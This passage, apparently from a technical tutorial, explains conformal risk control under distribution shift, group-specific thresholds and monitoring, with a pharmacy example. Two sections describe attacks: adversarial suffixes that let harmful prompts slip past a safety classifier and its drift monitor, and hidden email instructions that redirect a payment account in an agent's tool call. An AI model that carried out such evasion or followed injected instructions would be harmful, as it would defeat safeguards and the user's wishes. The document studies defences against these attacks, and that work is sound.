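| The drug database failed overnight and now works again | For one night | For one night | No |

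A monitor that sees only questions and scores needs no labels, but it cannot notice the new safety advice.

### Betting against exchangeability

A *conformal test martingale* tracks the capital from a series of bets against the assumption that the data are exchangeable, and large growth in that capital is evidence of a change. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses these martingales to decide when a model needs retraining.

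1. Each new case gets a p-value, which is the share of cases so far, itself included, that have a lower score (with ties broken at random). While the cases are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the p-values are not uniform. To bet on high values, the gambler multiplies the capital by 0.5 + p after each case. This factor averages 1 when p is uniform, so the expected capital stays at 1.
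3. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital *ever* reaches c is then at most 1/c.

Suppose the pharmacy's next four p-values are 0.90, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.95. The capital starts at 1 and becomes 1.40, 1.82, 1.46 and then 2.11. If the p-values then stayed at 0.90, the capital would pass 100 after 12 more questions. In practice the growth slows, because the new cases join the comparison group and high scores stop being unusual. Vovk and colleagues spread the capital over bets on high values, bets on low values and no bet, so they don't have to guess the direction of the change.

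If the pharmacy raises an alarm when the gambler's capital reaches 100, the chance of a false alarm over the system's whole life is at most 1%, however often anyone checks. But the gambler slowly loses money while nothing changes, and after a later change the capital has to recover those losses before it can trigger an alarm. The CUSUM procedure avoids this delay by tracking the ratio of the current capital to its lowest earlier value. If the alarm is set to go off when that ratio reaches 10,000, false alarms will eventually happen, but the average wait for one is at least 10,000 cases.

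In both guarantees, a false alarm is one raised while the cases are still exchangeable, so a correct alarm can signal a harmless change. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, then switched to red ones. A test based on a neural network's prediction errors took a median of 55 red wines to reach a capital of 100. A test based only on each wine's distance from the training wines took a median of 29, but it would react just as fast if the model predicted quality as well for red wines as for white.

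### Tracking the risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test the loss directly. They compute a lower confidence bound on the deployed model's loss that holds at all times simultaneously, and raise an alarm when the bound exceeds either a fixed limit or the loss at calibration plus a tolerance. If the loss never exceeds the limit, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ. An ordinary confidence bound loses its guarantee when it is recomputed after every label, just as a one-time certificate does. In their simulation, the ordinary bound's error rate soon exceeded the intended 10%.

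Such a test can also take the form of a bet that the chance of a loss exceeds its budget. With a budget of 10%, the pharmacy starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 1.9 after each case with a loss and by 0.9 after each case without one. If the chance of a loss is at most 10%, the factor averages at most 1, so the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 and raising a false alarm. If the chance of a loss rises to 30%, the capital typically reaches 20 after about 25 labelled cases. It takes about 70 cases if the chance rises to 20%, and about 450 if it rises to 15%.

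When the data drift, the test checks the average loss since monitoring began. If the loss averages 5% over the first 1,000 questions and then jumps to 15%, the overall average takes another 1,000 questions to reach 10%. The pharmacy can avoid this delay by starting a new test at every question and acting on the first alarm from any of them. The guarantee is then that the first false alarm takes at least 1/δ questions on average, so δ has to be far smaller than 5% to keep false alarms rare.

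In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits and monitored a classifier for a rise of ten percentage points in its error rate. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digits within the frame was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest to a human eye.

### Moving the threshold after every label

An operator can also skip detection and adjust the threshold continually. In *adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, each error makes the next prediction more cautious and each success makes it slightly less so. Their version adjusts the target error level from which the cut-off is computed. A later version moves the threshold itself, which for the pharmacy gives

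λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(α − Lₜ).

Here Lₜ is the loss on case t and η is the step size. With α = 0.10 and η = 0.05, a loss lowers the threshold by 0.045 and any other case raises it by 0.005.

| Threshold | Answer | Score | Outcome | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.420 | Good | 0.20 | Answered, no loss | 0.425 |
| 0.425 | Bad | 0.30 | Answered, loss | 0.380 |
| 0.380 | Bad | 0.40 | Withheld, no loss | 0.385 |
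| 0.385 | Good | 0.50 | Withheld, no loss | 0.390 |
| 0.390 | Bad | 0.38 | Answered, loss | 0.345 |

The original threshold of 0.42 would have let the third answer through.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the steps.

1. After T cases, λ_{T+1} = λ₁ + η(αT − total loss). Rearranging, the average loss is α + (λ₁ − λ_{T+1})/(ηT).
2. Scores are never negative, so a threshold below 0 stops all answers. No loss can then occur, and the threshold rises. It can therefore never fall below −η(1 − α).
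3. The average loss is therefore at most α + (λ₁ + η(1 − α))/(ηT).

In the example the last term is 9.3/T, so the average over 1,000 questions cannot exceed 10.93%. The proof makes no assumption about the data. It also does not require a monotone loss, so a similar rule works for selective risk if the threshold moves only after the system answers. The allowed excess over α is then divided by the number of answers instead of T. But if the threshold ever falls below every score, the system stops answering permanently, because abstaining does not move the threshold.

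For prediction sets, Gibbs and Candès prove a limit on how far the error rate can be above or below α. With their preferred step size of 0.005 and a target of 10%, the gap after T cases is at most 181/T, so it takes 18,100 cases for this limit to fall to one percentage point.

### A good average with a bad stretch

CRC bounds the expected loss on the next case, provided the cases are exchangeable. The adaptive rule's bound holds for any data, but it covers only the average loss over past cases, so the loss can still be very high over some stretches.

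Suppose the pharmacy's system handles 1,000 questions without a loss. The threshold rises from 0.42 to 5.42, far above any possible score. The vendor then breaks the model, and every answer is wrong with a score of 0.50. The system gives 110 wrong answers in a row before it withholds one, yet the average loss over all 1,110 questions is 9.9%, within the budget. Capping the threshold at 1 reduces the run to 12 wrong answers, and the upper bound still holds because a cap only makes the rule more cautious.

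The same sum applies to any stretch of K cases in which the threshold does not hit the cap. The average loss over the stretch is α plus the fall in the threshold divided by ηK. If the threshold falls from 1 to 0.40 over 120 questions, the average loss over those questions was exactly 20%.

*Rolling RC*, the method in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (2022), extends online control to general losses, including the length of the current run of errors. With only 90% long-run coverage controlled, errors came in longer runs than they would have if they were independent, and controlling run length limits this. The method controls only the losses it is given. In a test on estimating depth from images, it was set to control coverage over the whole image, but coverage at the image's centre fell below 60% in 17% of time steps.

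A larger step shortens bad stretches but makes the threshold move more when nothing has changed. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) show in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that some of this movement is unavoidable, because even a perfect threshold has more losses in some periods than in others by chance. Over 10,000 independent cases, each with a 10% chance of a loss, the number of losses has a standard deviation of 30, but the pharmacy's rule allows at most nine more than the budget. The rule therefore has to tighten the threshold after bad luck alone. Gui and colleagues prove that if the allowed deviation over T cases grows at least as fast as √T, a rule can also match the next-case accuracy of ordinary conformal prediction on i.i.d. data, up to a constant factor. Any tighter limit reduces that accuracy.

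DtACI, the method in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), runs many step sizes at once and favours those that have recently worked best.

### What similarity weights add

If the long-run guarantee comes from the update alone, reweighting old cases can improve only short-run performance. Opoku and Banahene (2026) measured that improvement in *PromptShift-CRC*. Their rule gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one, relies on recent prompts when the current one is unfamiliar, and adjusts its target level as Gibbs and Candès do. The threshold is a limit that each response's true risk should exceed only 10% of the time, so a higher threshold is more cautious here.

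They first simulated five kinds of prompt stream, with three abrupt changes in each and 30 runs per kind. The table shows how often the risk exceeded the threshold.

| Method | Whole stream | First 150 prompts after a change | Worst 120 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 66.6% | 80.2% | 98.6% |
| PromptShift-CRC without the update | 12.1% | 21.4% | 38.7% |
| Update with a short window of recent prompts | 9.9% | 8.8% | 18.8% |
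| PromptShift-CRC | 9.9% | 9.0% | 18.6% |
| DtACI | 9.1% | 7.9% | 15.8% |

The update did nearly all the work, and even the best method had stretches well over the target.

Tests on real outputs gave similar results. GPT-2 continued 4,000 prompts, grouped into four bands by toxicity, and a classifier scored the continuations. Just after the band changed, a fixed threshold failed on 14.4% of prompts, PromptShift-CRC on 9.5%, and the plain update on 9.3% with its longest window and 10.0% with a short one. On MMLU exam questions, the risk that mattered for the threshold hardly differed between subjects, and a fixed threshold failed on only 9.7%.

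In every main setting, PromptShift-CRC's failure rate after a change was within 0.55 percentage points of the rate for plain updates that were equally cautious on average. Its practical advantage is that it doesn't require choosing a window. The shortest window was best on the simulated streams and the longest on the toxicity data, and PromptShift-CRC always beat the worst window. Opoku and Banahene suggest that the weights add little because similar prompts share a topic, and topic only weakly predicts risk.

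They also tested whether unfamiliar prompts could serve as a warning. In the GPT-2 test, the 10% of prompts least like past prompts had a failure rate 4.4 percentage points *lower* than the rest.

### Becoming cautious after an alarm

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied models that choose from a list of options, with a 10% limit on selective risk. They certified one threshold on ordinary data and another on two stand-in shifts. After an alarm, the system uses the stricter threshold.

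Each test stream had 200 ordinary items followed by 200 that could come from a shifted source. When all of the last 200 were shifted, CUSUM tests on the risk score or on distance from past inputs caught 97–100% of moves to new subject areas or new classes, on average within 13 items. The same tests caught at most 1% of changes in class frequencies. A test on the model's predicted labels caught 95% of those changes with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 items. Its false-alarm rates were 6% and 10%, above the 5% target. Accuracy did not fall when class frequencies changed, so many of these correct alarms flagged a change that did little harm.

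When the streams shifted to MMLU questions, the share over budget fell from 98% to 44% with the smaller model and from 100% to 84% with the larger one. The switch may not account for the whole drop, because the comparison system also used a different risk score and threshold. On customer requests that often matched none of the options, the smaller model's share of streams over budget rose from 20% to 38% with the switch. The system answered 5% of requests instead of 14%, but the answers it gave were no safer, which can happen with selective risk.

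In a separate comparison, Saeed and colleagues kept the risk score fixed and applied the stricter threshold only to unfamiliar inputs. At the 10% budget, this left the number of tests over budget unchanged, at 4 of 27 for the smaller model and 6 of 27 for the larger one. Applying the stricter threshold to every input reduced these counts to 3 and 2, but it also reduced the share of inputs the larger model answered by 7.4 percentage points. They found this rule after seeing the results and say it needs confirmation.

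### Safety classifiers without labels

Operators of safety classifiers, which flag harmful prompts, rarely get labels in real time. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested what operators can do with classifier scores alone. A monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with an initial sample and raised an alarm when the two distributions differed too much. Each of 800 runs fed one of four classifiers 500 harmless prompts and then 300 prompts from one of five shifted sources, mostly harmful.

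In 86.8% of runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching unshifted stream. With the shorter window, the average delay was about 40 prompts. Every shifted stream eventually set off the monitor, so all the failures were premature or false alarms. False alarms became a bigger problem when Leong mixed in harmless code, creative writing and conversation, which raised the false-alarm rate for one classifier from 4.3% to 23.4%.

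A dangerous shift can be hard to detect. In a small test with 22 prompts, attackers' suffixes made one classifier score harmful prompts as safe. The scores then looked like those of ordinary traffic, so the monitor missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs.

After an alarm, Leong's system reweighted its old calibration data without new labels, aiming for 90% coverage. For three of the four classifiers, the weight estimator separated old prompts from new ones perfectly and gave every old prompt the same minimum weight, so the reweighting had no effect. Compressing the prompts' representations to 32 dimensions raised coverage for Llama Guard, one of those three, from 55.5% to 88.5% on a set of jailbreak prompts. This improvement is not guaranteed, because the calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones all counted as harmful, so the labels had shifted along with the inputs.

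### Late, missing and selected labels

Risk tracking and adaptive updates both depend on labels from the running system. If the labels arrive late, the system keeps giving wrong answers until the first correction, then overcorrects when many labels that reveal errors arrive at once. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves that a delay of up to D rounds multiplies the step terms in the long-run bound by D. For the pharmacy's rule, a delay of 60 questions raises the largest possible excess of wrong answers from 9 to 62.

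*Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) averages labels that arrive together into one step, which limits overcorrection but slows the response. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) instead runs D separate copies of the rule in rotation. The label from each copy's previous turn arrives before its next turn, but each copy is updated on only one case in D. Neither method helps if the labels are out of date, so *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) examines whether late labels are still informative about the cases they will be used for.

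Missing labels are dangerous if the software records them as "no loss". If pharmacists check a random fifth of answers, the update would hold the recorded loss near 10%, but the true loss could be 50%. The pharmacy can instead count each error found as five, which is correct on average. But one error would then lower the threshold by 0.245 instead of 0.045, so the update would need a smaller step.

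Selective labelling, which already biases recalibration, can also push the adaptive threshold the wrong way. Withheld questions always have a loss of 0, so if the rule updates only on the withheld questions that pharmacists review, every update raises the threshold, which climbs from 0.42 to 1 after 116 reviews. Checking questions at random avoids this but slows detection. If pharmacists checked one question in five at random, the betting test would need about 350 questions to collect the roughly 70 labels it takes to detect a rise to 20%.

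## Separate thresholds for separate groups

Monitoring and recalibration can keep the pharmacy's overall loss within budget even while half the answers about children are wrong. A separate threshold for each group prevents this. It also protects the system when the mix of groups changes, even if nobody notices. Separate thresholds require more labels, and the system usually answers fewer questions.

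### The groupwise rule and its proof

Researchers call this method *groupwise* or *Mondrian* calibration, after the painter who divided his canvases into rectangles. A fixed rule places each case in exactly one group. For a group g with n_g calibration cases and losses between 0 and B, the pharmacy takes the largest threshold λ on its list for which

(the sum of the group's losses at λ + B) / (n_g + 1) ≤ α_g.

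The CRC rule sets each group's threshold using only that group's cases and its budget α_g. A new question gets its group's threshold. If no threshold qualifies for a group, the system answers no questions from that group.

*Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) proves that each group's expected loss is at most that group's budget. Here is the proof for the pharmacy's gate.

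1. List the group labels of all n + 1 cases in order, and treat the list as known.
2. Shuffling the cases within one group leaves the list unchanged. The joint distribution of the whole sequence is the same in every order, so given the list it is still the same after any such shuffle.
3. If the next case belongs to group g, it is therefore exchangeable with the n_g calibration cases in that group. The CRC theorem then bounds its expected loss by α_g.
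4. This holds for every list that ends in g. Averaging over those lists gives E[loss | the next case is in g] ≤ α_g.

Suppose the pharmacy has labelled 180 questions about adults and 20 about children, with a 10% budget for each group. A single threshold would allow 19 losses across all 200 questions, and ten or more of them could be on questions about children. Separate thresholds would allow 17 losses on questions about adults and one on questions about children.

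*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) compares a single threshold with a separate threshold for each task, using a simulated robot arm that handles ten different objects. The robot picks the best of several candidate movements and abstains if that movement's risk score is too high. A movement counts as unsafe mainly when it uses too much force for the object, and the goal was to keep the unsafe share of executed movements within 5%. Over repeated random splits, the single threshold met this limit in only 71% of splits for the worst task, moving a ketchup bottle. With separate thresholds, the limit was met in at least 93% of splits for every task. These thresholds ranged from 0.041 for ketchup to 0.78 for cream cheese. They reduced the share of chosen movements that the robot executed from 80% to 74%, and its success rate from 71% to 69%.

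The theorem is stated as a limit on the unsafe share of executed movements, but the formula divides the number of unsafe executed movements by the number of all decisions. If the robot executes 74% of movements, a rate of 5% over all decisions can mean that 6.8% of executed movements are unsafe.

### Changes between groups and within them

Let q_g be the share of new questions that fall in group g, and R_g the expected loss in that group. The overall expected loss is the sum of q_g × R_g over all groups. If every R_g is at most α, the overall expected loss is too, whatever the shares are. In the earlier example, where the share of easy questions fell from 70% to 40% and the loss rose to 16%, separate thresholds that held the expected loss to 10% on both easy and hard questions would have kept the overall expected loss within budget. Reweighting can also correct for a new mix, but it requires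 an estimate of that mix.

The guarantee requires the cases within each group to be distributed as they were during calibration. A new generator, a stricter annotation policy or harder questions about children would all break the guarantee.

In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) show how completely group thresholds can fail when the groups themselves change. They studied CLIP and two similar models, which classify images by matching them to text descriptions. They treated each of 1,000 object classes as a group and aimed for 90% coverage. Because the true class of a new image is unknown, the method tests each candidate class against that class's own threshold.

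On photographs, using a separate threshold for each class raised coverage of the worst class from about 20% to between 52% and 55%. Sharma and Dutta then applied the same thresholds to sketches of the same objects. With CLIP, the prediction sets covered 87% of all sketches but none of those in the worst class. The thresholds learned from photographs had a rank correlation of 0.09 to 0.20 with the thresholds needed for sketches, and about 55% of classes needed a more cautious threshold than the one learned from photographs.

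A group with no calibration cases gets no answers under the rule, which is the right default if the grouping rule classifies the group as new. But a question about a new gene therapy may count as a question about an adult and get the adults' threshold. Singh and colleagues tested their system on three tasks left out of training, and on one of them, the ketchup task, the median share of unsafe executed movements was 9.4%, almost twice the budget.

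### The price in labels

The left-hand side of the groupwise rule is at least B/(n_g + 1), so each group needs at least B/α − 1 labels before the system can answer any of its questions. With B = 1, that is 9 labels for a 10% budget and 99 for a 1% budget. Ten groups with 1% budgets need at least 990 labels. In a random sample of all traffic, a group that makes up 2% of questions would reach 99 labels only after about 4,950 questions had been labeled. The pharmacy can avoid this by sampling each group separately, because the guarantee depends only on the cases within a group.

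No deterministic rule can get by with fewer labels if it uses only that group's calibration data and has to work for every exchangeable distribution. Aldirawi and Guo proved this in November 2026 with the shuffling argument used earlier for a single threshold. If n_g harmless cases and one harmful case are put in random order, the harmful case comes last with probability 1/(n_g + 1). A rule that answers when all n_g calibration cases are harmless can therefore have an expected loss of B/(n_g + 1). If that is more than α, the system must abstain even then. If the rule also ignores the order of the calibration cases and can choose any threshold in an interval, it must abstain whatever the calibration data are. The theorem does not rule out pooling groups, using outside knowledge or randomizing. With a 1% budget, for example, the system could answer a random 1% of questions in a group with no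 labels, because the loss cannot exceed the share answered.

Small groups also often can't use their whole budget. With 18 labels and a 10% budget, the rule allows no losses, so the threshold is just below the lowest-scoring bad answer. If every answer in the group is bad and no scores are tied, the expected loss is 1/19, or 5.3%. With a nineteenth label, the rule would allow one loss and the expected loss would rise to 2/20, exactly the budget. Aldirawi and Guo prove that no deterministic rule that ignores the order of the cases can avoid leaving part of the budget unused in the worst case.

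Sharma and Dutta recalibrated each class separately, using a few labelled sketches per class. With five or fewer labels per class, every prediction set contained all 1,000 classes. With ten, coverage for the worst class was 41% to 46%, and with 15, or 15,000 labels in total, it rose only to about 53%.

The 53% does not contradict the guarantee, which holds for each class on average over calibration draws and does not ensure that all 1,000 thresholds will be good at once. With 15 labels, the threshold for a 90% target is the highest of the 15 scores, which gives an average coverage of 15/16, or 94%. But the true coverage varies with the draw of labels, and the lowest among 1,000 classes would typically be about 63%. Testing each class on the 35 or so remaining sketches adds more noise, which would bring the lowest measured coverage to about 55% even if the method were exactly valid.

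### All groups at once

A hospital may want to promise that no group exceeds its budget, which is a stronger claim than a separate guarantee for each group. Suppose the pharmacy uses CRC to calibrate a separate threshold for each of ten groups, with 99 labels per group. As calculated earlier, the true risk of such a threshold exceeds a 10% budget in about 46% of draws. If the groups' draws are independent, all ten groups are within budget with probability 0.54¹⁰, or about one in 500.

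High-probability certificates can be combined. If each of K groups has a certificate that fails with probability at most δ, the chance that at least one fails is at most Kδ. With ten certificates at 95% confidence, that chance could be as high as 50%, or 40% if failures are independent. The *Bonferroni correction* limits each group's failure probability to δ/K, which keeps the chance of any failure at or below δ. It requires no assumption about how failures in different groups are related.

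The table gives the fewest error-free labels each group needs for 95% confidence in all groups together.

| Number of groups | Failure allowance per group | Labels per group, 10% budget | Labels per group, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 29 | 299 |
| 5 | 1% | 44 | 459 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 51 | 528 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 94 | 986 |

Going from one group to ten raises the number of labels needed per group by about three quarters. The total rises much more because each group needs its own labels. A joint certificate for a 1% budget takes at least 5,280 labels across ten groups, compared with 299 for one group.

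The division can be unequal. A pharmacy could give a larger allowance to a group with few labels, provided it decides this without looking at the data used for the certificates. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* tested an unequal division, chosen on separate data to keep the system as useful as possible, and found no measurable gain.

### Cases that belong to several groups

A question about a child may also arrive at night, and the pharmacy may want guarantees for both children's questions and night-time questions. It could calibrate every combination separately, but ten yes-or-no properties create 1,024 combinations. With a 1% budget, calibrating them all would take more than 100,000 labels.

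The simplest alternative is to calibrate a threshold for each overlapping group using all its members, then give each question the lowest threshold among its groups.

1. Let λ̂_child be the threshold computed from all the children's questions. At that threshold, the expected loss on the next child's question is at most α.
2. Every child's question gets λ̂_child or something lower.
3. The loss never falls as the threshold rises, so the expected loss on children's questions is still at most α. The same argument works for night-time questions.

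This doesn't work for selective risk, which is not monotone in the threshold.

Guaranteeing a limit on the loss in each of several overlapping groups does not guarantee that limit over all questions. Suppose a third of questions concern children by day, a third children at night and a third adults at night. If the system gives no wrong answers about children at night but answers 20% of each of the other two kinds wrongly, the loss is 10% for children and 10% for night-time questions, but 13.3% over all questions. Adding "all questions" as another group fixes this.

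For prediction sets, the equivalent of using the lowest threshold is to build a set for each group and output their union. Enlarging a set cannot increase its loss, so each group stays within its budget, but the union can be larger than necessary. Aldirawi and Guo construct a model with three ordered labels in which the loss is the distance from the true label to the nearest label in the set. With a budget of 0.10, at least one group's risk is 0.06 or lower, no matter how much data there is.

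Their alternative is to calibrate the complete set that the system will output, using one cut-off shared by all groups. For each group, the method finds the cut-off at which the loss of the complete set is acceptable, and the system then uses the most cautious of these for everyone. This avoids the waste in the union, but one difficult group makes the sets larger for every group, and one group with too few labels makes the system output every candidate. Neither method is better in all their experiments.

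Multivalid methods instead fit a threshold that varies from case to case, so that it meets many overlapping requirements at once. Blot, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control*, extend a related method from prediction sets to monotone losses. Their guarantee has the form

E[w(X) × (loss − α)] ≤ 0

for every non-negative function w in a chosen class. If w is 1 for children's questions and 0 for all others, the formula limits the expected loss on children's questions to α. If w is 1 everywhere, it gives the ordinary CRC guarantee. If w is the likelihood ratio between an old and a new distribution of questions, the guarantee holds after that covariate shift too.

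Blot and colleagues minimise an objective whose slope in the direction of w is the weighted average of loss minus α, so this average is zero at the minimum. The objective uses a worst-case term in place of the next case. A penalty that stabilises the fit can loosen the bound. The operator also needs a class of functions that includes the groups that matter. If no groups are obvious, a neural network can learn one.

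### Roles in a tool call

The groups can also be parts of a single action. Suppose an assistant pays invoices by filling in a form, and an email contains hidden instructions to use a different account. Untrusted text may influence the wording of a message, but it should not determine the account. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* therefore assigns each field a role, such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command or content, and calibrates a threshold for each role. A violation occurs when untrusted text changes a field against the user's wishes and the system lets the change through.

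A single budget for all fields gives weak protection to rare roles. Let p be the share of fields with a given role and V the violation rate among them. Violations in that role contribute p × V to the overall rate, so if the overall rate is at most α, V can be as high as α/p. Targets made up about 12% of fields, so a 1% overall budget allows violations in up to 1%/0.12, or about 8%, of them. In the lung-cancer audit, a 10% error budget for all patients similarly allowed 44% of deaths to be missed.

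The operator would need an overall budget of 0.12% to hold targets to 1% using the overall rate alone. That requires at least 833 labelled fields, while collecting the 99 target fields for a separate threshold takes about 825. Separate thresholds therefore save hardly any labels, but they avoid applying the 0.12% budget to every harmless field.

The experiments replayed recorded runs of six language models under attack. On one benchmark, a single threshold with a 10% budget kept the overall violation rate to 2.9% but let through every attacked target field. The table gives averages over the six models. An attack succeeds if it changes at least one high-risk field.

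| | No defence | One threshold | A threshold per role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 39.7% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Tasks completed if the system rejects flagged calls | 35.1% | 27.4% | 9.9% |
| Tasks completed if it restores trusted values | 35.1% | 35.0% | 25.2% |
| Harmless fields blocked or changed | 0.0% | 16.4% | 30.6% |

The comparison is not quite fair to the single threshold, which had a 10% budget for whole actions while targets and credentials had budgets of 1% or 2%. The smaller budgets may explain some of the extra safety and much of the lost usefulness. A separate test gave every method the same 1% violation limit for targets. Single thresholds with various weightings of the loss either exceeded the limit, by as much as 20 percentage points, or cut task completion to as little as 0.4% on one model. Role thresholds kept violations between 0.0% and 0.3%, with 9% to 15% of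 tasks completed. That test used a score with access to the attacker's text, which a real system would not have.

Separate thresholds for each role also helped when the attacks or the model changed after calibration. With a 2% budget for targets, a single conformal threshold stayed within budget in 57.5% of shifted tests, while role thresholds stayed within it in all of them, with or without the conformal correction. No theorem guarantees this result. When attackers stopped reusing their exact text in the fields, however, a threshold fixed on the original attacks allowed violations in 4.8% of target fields on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrated role thresholds stayed within the budget, but only by interfering with 84% of harmless fields.

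Credentials were too rare to certify separately. The calibration sets held between 0 and 22 credential fields, and the lowest budget they could support averaged 6.7% for the model with the most fields and 63.6% for the model with the fewest. Even the 91 credential fields from all six models combined could certify only about 3%. The study therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands, which made a 1% budget possible. No credential violations occurred in the tests, but if credentials made up 5% of the pool, that budget would allow violations in 20% of credential fields.

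The label counts may also be too optimistic, because fields with the same role in one run are often related. For example, ten recipients of the same email are not ten independent cases. When runs often contain such related fields, *Beyond Aggregate Risk* recommends calibrating on one field per role from each run, or on whole runs.

### A tree of groups

Salem and colleagues arrange groups in a tree, with all questions at the top, subjects below and levels of difficulty within each subject. Each node gets its own threshold, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of nodes. The system first checks a question against the threshold of its most specific group. If that group has no certificate, or the question scores above its threshold, the system tries the next group up. It abstains only if no level accepts the question.

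One experiment tested a single threshold on questions with a different mix of difficulties from those used to calibrate it. The calibration set had equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, but half the test questions were hard. The limit on the error rate among answers was 10%. The table gives the share of random splits in which the measured error rate exceeded this limit.

| Model | One threshold | A threshold for each difficulty |
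|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% |

The separate thresholds in this test were plain groupwise ones, without the tree or the correction. The difficulty levels came from the model's own risk score, which could exaggerate the effect. When Salem and colleagues based the levels on another model's score, a single threshold exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of splits, compared with 2% to 7% for separate thresholds.

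On data whose mix had not changed, Qwen3-4B answered 85% of questions with a single threshold and 48% with the full tree. The tree cut its error rate from 7.0% to 1.8%, far below the 10% allowed, and the share of splits over the limit from 11% to zero. Without the Bonferroni correction, the model answered 58% of questions with the tree and still never exceeded the limit. The correction made little difference to safety with only five nodes, but on a benchmark with 57 subjects, removing it raised the share of splits over the limit from 0.6% to 14%. The model answered fewer than 2% of the questions on that benchmark.

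The study also compares a single threshold with a separate one for each subject, and the results are the same to the last digit. This is because the science benchmark has only one subject in the form they used, so both methods perform the same calculation. The comparison therefore doesn't test groupwise calibration. Salem and colleagues attribute the identical results to the unshifted data, on which they say a single threshold is already calibrated for every group. That can't be the reason, since groups such as adults and children can have very different error rates even on unshifted data.

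A more serious doubt about the tree is that most of its safety came from answering fewer questions. In another comparison, they set a single threshold so that it answered as many questions as the tree did, and it protected the worst difficulty level about equally well in five of six tests. An operator couldn't set an ordinary single threshold this way without knowing beforehand how many questions to answer.

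But this comparison favours the single threshold, because the risk score defined the levels of difficulty. A single threshold that allows answers to the 48% of questions with the lowest scores allows almost none in the hardest third, so there can be few mistakes there. Children's questions could get more wrong answers than adults' questions with the same scores, and a single threshold would not then protect children in this way.

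The tree also doesn't fully guarantee the error rate for each group, because a hard question rejected at its own level can still be answered at a higher node, where the certificate covers only the average over all the questions that reach that node. If that node answers 100 questions, 20 of them hard, and gets 10 wrong, all 10 errors could be on hard questions. Using the lowest applicable threshold would rule this out, but the system would answer even fewer questions.

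### Better training or separate thresholds

*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) compared group thresholds with training a model to work well for every group, using photographs of birds and of faces. In the bird data, waterbirds nearly always appear over water, so models tend to misclassify the few that appear on land. With an ordinary model, a single threshold and a coverage target of 90%, the prediction sets covered 89% of all images but only 51% of waterbirds on land.

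The loss in a group under a shared threshold has a simple formula. Let π be the group's share of the calibration distribution, R its loss and R′ the loss among all other cases. If the overall loss is exactly α, then α = πR + (1 − π)R′, and rearranging gives

R − α = (1 − π)(R − R′).

A small group can exceed the budget by almost the full difference between its loss and the loss on the rest of the data. Waterbirds on land made up 2.5% of the calibration set, so they had almost no influence on the shared threshold.

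Separate thresholds raised their coverage from 51% to 85% without changing the model. Octadion and colleagues repeated the test with five training methods, four of them designed to help the worst group, on features from four image models. The choice of training method changed worst-group coverage by up to 36 percentage points under a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points under separate thresholds. Retraining an entire network in three different ways gave a similar result on the bird data, with a range of 25 points under a shared threshold and 0.4 points under separate ones.

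In the setting above, better training did about as well as separate thresholds. Worst-group coverage was about 86% for the best training method with a shared threshold and 85% for the ordinary model with separate thresholds. Separate thresholds work for every model, partly because the groupwise guarantee holds for any score. The worst group still fell short of 90% because it is the lowest of four noisy figures, but the average over the groups was 90.2%.

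Changing the mix of groups moved worst-group coverage by at most 2.4 points under separate thresholds and at most 3.7 under a shared one. When only the mix changes, the average coverage over all cases changes but each group's coverage at a fixed threshold does not, so a shared threshold leaves the worst group as badly covered as before.

Separate thresholds achieve their coverage with larger prediction sets. For waterbirds on land, the average set grew from 1.08 labels to 1.28, out of two possible labels. Better training tended to make the worst group's sets smaller, though the evidence was too weak to rank the methods. In the pharmacy, the equivalent of a larger set is abstention. A model that is poor at children's questions can stay within budget by passing nearly all of them to a pharmacist, and only a better model or a better score will get children's nurses more answers.

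The pharmacy can usually tell whether a question concerns a child, but some groups are harder to identify. Octadion and colleagues predicted part of the group label from the image. In 30 of 34 tests, worst-group coverage stayed within two percentage points of its value with true labels. They advise against inferring a protected attribute, such as sex, where the inference would affect decisions about individuals.

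### Groups too small to calibrate

Pooling small groups gives them enough labels to set a threshold, but the guarantee then covers only the pool as a whole. By the formula above, if two groups of equal size differ by four percentage points in their loss at the chosen threshold, and the pool is exactly at its budget, the worse group exceeds the budget by two points. Pooling therefore does little harm when the groups have similar losses. Five labels from a group are little evidence that its loss is similar to the others', so the operator needs some other reason to think it is.

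Pooling also reduces protection against a change in the mix of roles. If credentials became a larger share of the pooled fields, the pool's loss could exceed its budget even if nothing changed within any role.

Algorithms can pool classes that have similar scores. Sharma and Dutta tried this on the sketches, using clusters learned from photographs. Overall coverage fell from 86% to 83%, and coverage of the worst class stayed at zero. More data per threshold did not help, because the classes that were difficult as sketches were not the ones that were difficult as photographs.

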